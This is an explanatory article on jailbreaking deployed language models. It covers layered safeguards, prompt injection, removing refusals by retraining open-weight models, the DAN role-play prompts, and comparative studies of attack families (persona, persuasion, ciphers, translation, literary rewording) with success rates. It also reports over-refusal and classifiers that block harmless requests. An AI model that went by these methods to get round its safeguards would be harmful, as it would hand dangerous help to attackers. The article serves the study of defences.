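# How defending deployed language models against jailbreaks became a priority

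## What a jailbreak is and what protects a deployed model

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers want these models to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus more dangerous, and to repair insecure software but not to write ransomware. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse of a model, from training to monitoring. Usage varies a little. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) treats "safeguards" and "guardrails" as synonyms, while *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies "guardrails" only to the policies, system messages and automated filters that act while the model is running.

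When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, jailbreaks were mostly an embarrassment. In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to issue an export control order, and Anthropic shut off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Much of the difficulty comes from how a model learns.

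### What the model knows and what refusal training changes

A language model acquires its knowledge by learning to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with its July 2026 family of models, lists public internet data, material from partner organisations, and text from users and human trainers as training data. Such a collection contains a great deal of chemistry, virology and network security. After this training, the model has broad abilities and does not consistently withhold any of them.

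Developers then put the model through a second stage, post-training, which shapes how it responds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods. Developers can train the model to imitate sample answers, including refusals. They can also have people, or another AI system following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and then train the model towards the preferred kind. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to the Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities unchanged. A model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may therefore still be able to explain it, and a prompt that avoids triggering the learned refusal can elicit the explanation.

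Developers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models, but the Frontier Model Forum points to two obstacles. The same research on pathogens helps a model assist with both vaccines and weapons, so thorough filtering would ruin the model for legitimate science. A model can also piece together a dangerous capability from harmless documents. Even a well-filtered model will use whatever knowledge a user pastes into the conversation.

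Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which means further training to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) checks this with a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, given after unlearning and again after some further training. If the model's score recovers, the knowledge had only been suppressed. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that small datasets may be enough to restore unlearned knowledge, and reported that developers relied more on protections added at deployment.

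### One request through a deployed service

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, show how much those protections matter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Suppose a user of a public chat service wants a program that encrypts a company's files and demands payment, and has disguised the purpose of the request.

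A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions about what the model should and should not do, which the company running the service places before the user's message. OpenAI uses the system prompt for its rules on when a model must ask for confirmation, partly because staff can change them quickly. A system prompt doesn't inspect or block anything, and it works only as far as training has taught the model to rank these instructions above the user's.

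**The model's own refusal.** The model processes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the request, then either answers or declines. It cannot check who the user is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models that refuse a direct request may comply when someone rephrases it, breaks it into steps or puts it in a different context. Making a model more cautious helps, but it also leads the model to refuse more harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of the most severe prompts but avoided needless refusal on only 69.6% of the benign ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the newer models, the figures were 94.3% and 98.9%. OpenAI accepted a loss of about two points in safety at this layer for a gain of nearly thirty in usefulness, which makes sense only if other layers catch what the model misses.

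**Safety classifiers** are separate, usually smaller, AI systems that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the answer's risk category and can stop it. For its two larger models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. A suspicious pattern pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs. Reading the answer as well as the request matters for the disguised ransomware, because a program that encrypts files for ransom may be recognisable even when the request for it was not.

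OpenAI measured how much high-risk material this system flagged in a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, it flagged 87.7% by checking prompts, 89.7% by checking answers and 94.8% with both, so the two checks seem to catch partly different cases. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Checking prompts as well as answers added less than a percentage point there, and the system missed about one in five of these difficult cases.

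Classifiers miss some harmful requests because the text doesn't contain the information needed to recognise them. A security professional hired by a company to break into its network does much the same things as a criminal, and Anthropic observes that only the context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates the two. An attacker can also split a task into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts. To deal with uncertainty, Anthropic uses a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and passed blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 mistakenly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but still blocked requests more readily than Opus 5.

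**Monitoring after the fact.** If the ransomware request gets past these defenses, the developer can't take back the answer but can still discover what happened. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for patterns across conversations, which can expose a series of requests that each looked innocent. This work depends on keeping records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow and have to read private conversations.

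**Account restrictions.** When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, block more of its requests, withdraw access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model that followed in September 2026, itself refuses a broader range of requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. Account restrictions can take into account a user's history, rather than the single message a classifier judges. But OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because the history of someone who defends networks can look a lot like an attacker's. It offers verified professionals a separate route, with looser limits on some work and continued monitoring. Identity checks matter because a banned attacker can try to open a new account.

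In this arrangement, which Anthropic and others call defence in depth, each of several imperfect safeguards can catch what the others miss. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one disguised request in ten, independently of each other, one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguises defeat both, about one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same errors.

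### Prompt injection and retraining

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where hostile text reaches the model through a document, a web page or a tool. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The safeguards above work poorly against this attack, because forwarding email is an ordinary request that gives a classifier trained on dangerous subjects little to detect, and suspending the account would punish the victim.

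The terms are unsettled here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the system prompt, which comes close to a jailbreak. Blue41, a site hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a broader method that can be used to achieve it. OpenAI tests the two problems separately. On its internal test of indirect injection, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, but this test doesn't measure how Astra handles a malicious user.

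An attacker can also remove a model's refusals by retraining it, which requires no clever prompt. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its parameters are available to download, run and modify. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which training on a few dozen harmful examples was sometimes enough to undo refusal training. The attacker then runs the altered model on private hardware, where the developer can't run a classifier, keep logs or close an account. About the only protection left is for the model never to have learned the harmful material, which makes filtering its training data more attractive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text with versions trained on filtered text. Its strong filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. The paper reports the best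 resistance to tampering from a version that combined this filter with additional safety training.

### What the attacker can see

Hong and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers, like an ordinary customer of ChatGPT or Claude. A grey-box attacker also gets partial signals, such as the model's confidence in each word. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output, so the attacker can calculate which changes to make instead of guessing. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

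Developers often give their testers more access than a real attacker would have, so a jailbreak found in testing could take an attacker much longer to find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside red-teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) read the reasoning of its monitoring model and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This extra access is meant to produce a cautious estimate of risk, and the Frontier Model Forum compares it with security tests in which the tester starts inside the network.

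### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and how to count them

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to find a new technique for each one. Anthropic adds a third, minor kind, which gets past the classifiers only for requests in the safety margin, where the answer was probably harmless anyway.

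There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal rather than narrow. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. OpenAI asked its private testers for attacks that produced prohibited output on multiple examples, and then tried those attacks on longer tasks. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the threshold is given. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported in June 2026 that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Such arguments are partly about capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

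Two rates recur throughout the research. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks. If a test uses the same attack on 200 harmful requests and obtains 30 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 15%. If the system also turns away 40 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false refusal rate is 4%. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would turn away 40,000 of them.

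An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

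The rate also depends on which safeguards are active. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards in place during initial red-teaming, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added protections in response, it solved none using that attack.

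That last zero applies to a static attack, which is fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack against the particular defence it faces, and this may defeat a defence that stops every known static attack. Static tests can also mislead when used to compare models. OpenAI built its fixed set for Astra from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and it notes that those models' lower scores on the set were to be expected.

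## Public release and the first hand-written jailbreaks, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" and expected little attention. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The chatbot had a million within five days. In its launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that its filter would miss some unsafe content and block some harmless text. The company described the release as part of "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and applies what it learns to the next one.

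Users tested ChatGPT's refusals as soon as it was released. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the results in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* and reported that people had found several working methods by the end of the first day.

### How jailbreaks spread and how OpenAI patched them

The best-known early jailbreak began as a Reddit post in December 2022. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student had asked ChatGPT to play "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character that didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. In character, the chatbot blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder, explained how to pull out someone's teeth as painfully as possible, and predicted the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* listed swearing,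 slurs and conspiracy theories among the other results.

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. The company declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that it was updating the model every week. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 went viral in February 2023.

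By then Alex Albert, a computer science student, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit jailbreak prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described a small but growing jailbreaking community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, though it might warn, suspend or ban someone who kept sending prompts that broke its policies.

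OpenAI mostly fixed flaws after people had found them. Rumman Chowdhury, who was organising a public test of chatbots, called the process "scattershot" in O'Brien (2023), *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards*. Someone found a flaw, it spread on Twitter, and the developer might fix it if it was bad enough or the person complaining was influential. Tech Monitor reported that testers usually tried tricks until one succeeded, and developers then added it to the training data so that the model would resist similar ones. OpenAI also automated part of the search. According to a passage that Willison quoted in March 2023, its researchers had one chatbot attack another and trained ChatGPT on the successful attacks.

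This kind of training teaches a model to resist attacks that people have already found, and perhaps similar ones. Kevin Liu, who had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, told the Post that many safeguards seemed "tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities".

In May 2023, O'Brien reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies had agreed, in coordination with the White House, to let thousands of people attack their models that summer at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

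### What people were sharing

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the fullest record of this period in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks. To identify these, the researchers relied largely on the labels users had given the prompts, then had three people check a random sample of 400, and the three agreed almost perfectly.

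Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and the most active of these posted 36 prompts over 250 days. Reddit and Discord were the main channels until August 2023, but from September websites supplied about three-quarters of new jailbreaks. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer that watched only public forums would have learned of it months late.

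The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between length and success. Most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to harmless prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game or story, which makes jailbreaks hard to filter by subject.

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues sorted them into groups with similar wording and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions covering 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and tested each combination five times, for 107,250 samples. An attack counted as successful only if the model answered the question. The table gives some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT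 at the time.

| Type of question | Without a jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 types | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The overall average of 68.5% is a poor measure of danger because it includes questions about lobbying and personal finance, which the model usually answered even without a jailbreak. A typical jailbreak made the model slightly less likely to answer those questions. The rows for fraud, illegal activity and malware show far more clearly what refusal training achieved and how easily a copied prompt bypassed it. GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had the same overall average.

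It is harder to say how long a jailbreak kept working. One of the most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days, but it may have stopped working much earlier. Repeating the test on later versions of GPT-3.5 gives a better idea. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version, where the best prompt in the main set fell to 47.7%. As a group, then, these jailbreaks still worked after at least one major update. The tests used fixed versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, so they cannot show how quickly the weekly updates to ChatGPT stopped a particular wording of DAN.

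The November improvement also made the model refuse a simple sum placed inside one of the blocked prompts. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself, whatever the question. Modest rewording raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 85.7%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original prompt.

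All these rates belong to the models of 2023, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

### Two explanations for the failures

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks follow from the way developers train models, and identified two weaknesses.

One proposed explanation for jailbreaks is competing objectives. A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would disobey harmless-looking instructions or be a very improbable continuation of the text. The model's training to follow instructions or predict text may then outweigh its training to refuse. DAN worked partly in this way, through its many rules for staying in character.

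The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training carries over to fewer situations than the model's abilities do. Refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the varied text from which the model gains its abilities, so the model can understand requests in unusual forms that it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Developers had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have been especially likely to refuse these requests. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the results. They labelled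 every answer by hand.

When the researchers sent the 32 requests unchanged, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of them with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and at least one attack worked for every request on each model. On the 317 new requests, the best attack succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. These attacks combined several simple techniques, most of which succeeded less than half the time alone. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic and did not score the answer's accuracy, so the rates measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful their answers were.

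When the researchers changed two attacks so that their instructions no longer worked against a refusal, success with GPT-4 dropped from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other, as the competing objectives explanation predicts. To test mismatched generalisation, they disguised requests in a text encoding. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and gave harmful answers 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 3% of the time, mostly because it couldn't understand the question.

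Claude v1.3 also showed the limits of patching. Anthropic appears to have trained it specifically against harmful role-play, and every role-play jailbreak in the study failed, but other methods still worked. Claude even refused a harmless request presented in the same way as the role-play jailbreaks, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to do a sum.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves, because developers train models to pursue competing objectives and refusal training must cover each new ability. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode a message cannot recognise it as dangerous, even if the model can read it easily.

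This argument is strongest when a disguise depends on a skill the filter lacks. It applies less to a filter that is smaller than the model but can still read everything the model reads. Three external filters that Shen and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5 lowered the average attack success rate by only 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the filters' training data was too limited, which would make coverage more of a problem than size.

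Both explanations are still current, but nobody has settled how much of the problem they account for. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and described their own evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation from combining attacks that a model could resist individually.

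### Why deployment raised the stakes

Public release exposed a model's flaws to far more people than the few who can use a laboratory model. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, according to Nairametrics' *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users as OpenAI launches GPT-4 Turbo* (2023). The number passed 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and CTV News put it at 900 million in late February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a "collective" total of 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, which may include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT. If one user in 100,000 wanted seriously harmful help, that would be 1,000 people in 2023 and 12,000 in September 2026.

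Few users would need any skill to jailbreak a chatbot, because everyone using the same version is talking to the same model, and a prompt that works for its author will usually work for anyone who copies it. Many prompts also worked on other companies' models. Shen and colleagues found that the most effective jailbreaks, mostly written for ChatGPT, succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, an open-weight model. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a Wired article, mentions a single jailbreak that worked on GPT-4, Bing, Google's Bard and Claude. Sharing one model also helps the defender, since an update such as OpenAI's in November 2023 reaches every user of the hosted service.

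People also use these models through other companies' products. OpenAI sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send prompts to its models and receive answers. Nairametrics reported that two million developers were building on OpenAI's platform in 2023, along with more than 92% of Fortune 500 companies. A weakness in a model can therefore appear in a shopping assistant or coding tool whose maker had no part in training the model.

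Willison recorded API traffic of 200 million tokens a minute for 2023 and 6 billion for October 2025, a thirtyfold increase, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold. In 2026 OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Almost all of this traffic is presumably ordinary business, but the same access lets an attacker automate the kind of jailbreak attempts that Reddit users typed by hand in 2022.

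### What a thousand tries can do

An attack that rarely works is still likely to succeed at least once if it is tried enough times. If each independent try has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an attack that works once in a thousand tries on average, that chance is about 63% after 1,000 tries and about 95% after 3,000.

At ten seconds a try, a program could make 1,000 attempts in under three hours. If the developer cuts the chance that a single try succeeds by a factor of ten, to 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries drops to about 10%, but 10,000 tries bring it back to 63%. A thousand people trying once each have the same combined chance as one person trying 1,000 times, and whoever succeeds can post the prompt for the others.

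The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Developers can set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, as Wei and colleagues did in their main tests. The same prompt then produces essentially the same answer, so repeating it achieves little. Repetition also doesn't help against a model that reliably resists the whole method, as Claude v1.3 did with the role-play jailbreaks.

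An average success rate can hide the same problem. A rate of 0.1% might mean that every request has a one in a thousand chance on each try, or that one request in a thousand always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker with one particular request still has only a 0.1% chance of success after 1,000 tries.

The results from Wei and colleagues on the 317 requests are a small test of this. With GPT-4, the three attacks failed on about 7%, 14% and 14% of the requests. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on about 0.1%, less than one request in the set. They actually failed together on 4%, or about 13 requests, so some requests were harder to get answered whatever the method. With Claude, only two of the three attacks ever worked. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1.4% of requests, and the observed figure was 1%.

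Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failed attempts. The rewordings that got past GPT-3.5's November safeguard took fewer than ten attempts on average, and someone who sees which changes help can concentrate on those. Account bans reduce attackers' chances by limiting the number of tries.

### How much harm the early jailbreaks could do

In 2023 one could reasonably argue that jailbreaks did little harm. The models had learned largely from public text, so a jailbroken chatbot could tell people little that they could not find with a search engine. The published examples mostly fit that view. Metz described one jailbreak that produced instructions for picking locks and another that produced instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, neither of which is hard to find online.

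Even some jailbreakers thought this might change. One, named Kumar, told Vice that the impact might not be large "right now" but could multiply quickly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2023 that he expected the stakes to "go up a *lot* over time", and said the company was considering paying people who reported weaknesses.

The comparison with a search engine always worked best for facts. Someone who finds a technical document still has to understand it, adapt it to their situation and troubleshoot failures, and a capable model can help with all three. As models improved, they could also do much of the work themselves. For example, a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the CyberGym tasks when OpenAI turned blocking off, and no search engine could have attempted them. Documented cases of misuse in 2025 and 2026 weakened the comparison further.

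## The main families of attack, 2023 to 2026

DAN and its imitators belong to one of several families of jailbreak. Between 2023 and 2026, attackers and researchers also got past refusals by persuading the model, disguising the request, spreading it over a conversation, using software to search for a prompt that works, or putting part of the request into an image or a recording. Many effective attacks combine several of these methods.

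Few studies test the families on the same models under the same conditions. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does so for 13 attacks and ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the success rates of nine of these attacks on four of the models.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
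|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of ready-made jailbreak prompts | 92.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 56.0% |
| Persuasion | 62.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 66.0% |
| Cipher | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Translation into other languages | 68.5% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| Request recast as programming code | 49.5% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Conversation over several turns | 70.0% | 53.0% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Search guided by a model's internal signals | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
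| Search run by another model | 67.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 80.0% |
| Mass resampling | 42.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% |

Developers have since replaced all four models, and the first two columns are now only of historical interest. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly made progress against most of these attacks. But Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on five of the nine, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance. Developers could have trained on HarmBench, which had been public since early 2024, but Xu and colleagues concluded from two further experiments that this did not explain the improvement.

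### Personas and fiction

A persona jailbreak asks the model to speak as a character or to treat a harmful request as part of a story. It exploits competing objectives, because a refusal would break the character or spoil the story. Refusal training has trouble covering this because fiction about crime is legitimate. A model that refused every prompt that mentioned a poisoner would be useless to a crime writer, so developers have to teach it to distinguish a story about a poisoning from poisoning instructions presented as a story.

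People copy persona prompts from each other, so the main sign of these attacks is repetition. Xu and colleagues note that hand-designed attacks tend to reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Developers responded by training models on known examples and, it seems, by recognising the text of the prompts. In the first row of the table, variants of ready-made prompts succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests how well these defences worked.

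Freshly written role-play still works better than most simple techniques. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni between October 2025 and January 2026. They used 363 scenarios written by 26 experienced red-teamers, covering illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Role-play was the only one of six techniques that clearly did better than adding noise or distractions to the prompt, with about three times the odds of success. Telling the model to ignore its instructions did worse than adding noise.

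Across all six techniques, attacks in English succeeded 11.3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.1% against GPT-5, 31.2% against Qwen Omni and 50.5% against Pixtral Large. Any answer that an annotator rated even mildly harmful counted as a success. On the same scenarios, the success rates against these developers' previous models were 10.7%, 19.2%, 38.6% and 62.4%, respectively. The two most vulnerable model families improved noticeably, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models hardly changed.

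### Persuasion and false claims of authority

Language models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat members of their own group more leniently. Developers then reward the models for being polite and cooperative. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, consider this the most plausible reason why models respond to social pressure, though they say nobody knows. Refusal training can't simply teach a model to ignore such appeals, because a user who claims to be a doctor often is one, and the claim may be a good reason to answer.

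Meincke and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. They compared prompts that used one of seven principles of influence with prompts of similar length and tone that did not. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Attributing the request to a famous expert raised compliance from 25% to 35%. The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came from first getting the model to agree to an easier request, which is also a simple form of escalation.

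The increase is more informative than the starting rate because the researchers chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with. All three models had reasoning enabled, so they worked through the request before answering. In an earlier study, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% in GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning step. That study also used a milder request, to insult the user, so the smaller effect in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that models had become harder to persuade.

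A persuasion technique can raise compliance in one model and lower it in others. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The technique lowered compliance by 15.5 percentage points on GPT-5.6 Sol and by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

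Those requests asked for negative opinions about institutions, not for dangerous help. Jordan also tried the technique on public benchmark requests that the models had refused. None of the six models complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied less. Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them. The models were apparently refusing because of what the answers would let someone do, not because of the topic.

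Flattery, urgency and credentials that have no bearing on the technical question are signs of persuasion. The model's reasoning sometimes contains signs too; Meincke and colleagues found mentions there of the user's attempts at flattery. Xu and colleagues suggest that training models to reason about safety rules before answering helps explain o1-mini's low rates. Identity checks for professionals address false authority more directly, because the developer no longer has to rely on an unsupported claim.

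### Disguise by encoding, language or style

Some attacks disguise a request by changing its form but not its meaning, for example by writing it in a cipher or another language. They exploit mismatched generalisation, the gap between what a model can understand and what it has learned to refuse. Developers can add these disguises to refusal training, but they can't list every form of a request that a capable model could understand.

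As Wei and colleagues had found, a cipher works only if the model can read it. This may be why the cipher attack succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 42.5% of the time on the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 0.5% success rate on o1-mini suggests that safety training can fix this vulnerability. The translation attack's success rate instead fell from 68.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 17% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% on o1-mini.

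Changing the language does not always help an attacker. Ford and colleagues had people translate their scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and the odds that a role-play attack would succeed fell by more than half. They attribute this to safety training based mainly on English, but a model trained to refuse in English should, if anything, refuse less reliably in Spanish. Translation may instead have weakened the prompts. Ford and colleagues doubt this because harmful images became more effective in Spanish, but weaker text could leave an image's effect intact.

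Encoded text is easy to spot because it contains unusual characters or improbable sequences of letters. A filter can flag it, or decode it and then check the content. Detectors can also use the model's activations. Xu and colleagues tested one such detector on two small open-weight models, and it stopped every cipher attack that had previously worked. It cut the success rate of translated requests by only 20% on one model and 49% on the other, perhaps because ordinary text in another language produces activations that are much less abnormal.

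Literary style is harder still to filter, because the text is fluent and uses ordinary words. The largest test of this kind is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers took harmful requests from AILuminate, an existing safety benchmark, and had an AI model rewrite them in five styles drawn from the humanities, including fiction, bureaucratic prose, scholastic theology and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each rewritten prompt kept the harmful goal but presented it as a task of interpretation or analysis.

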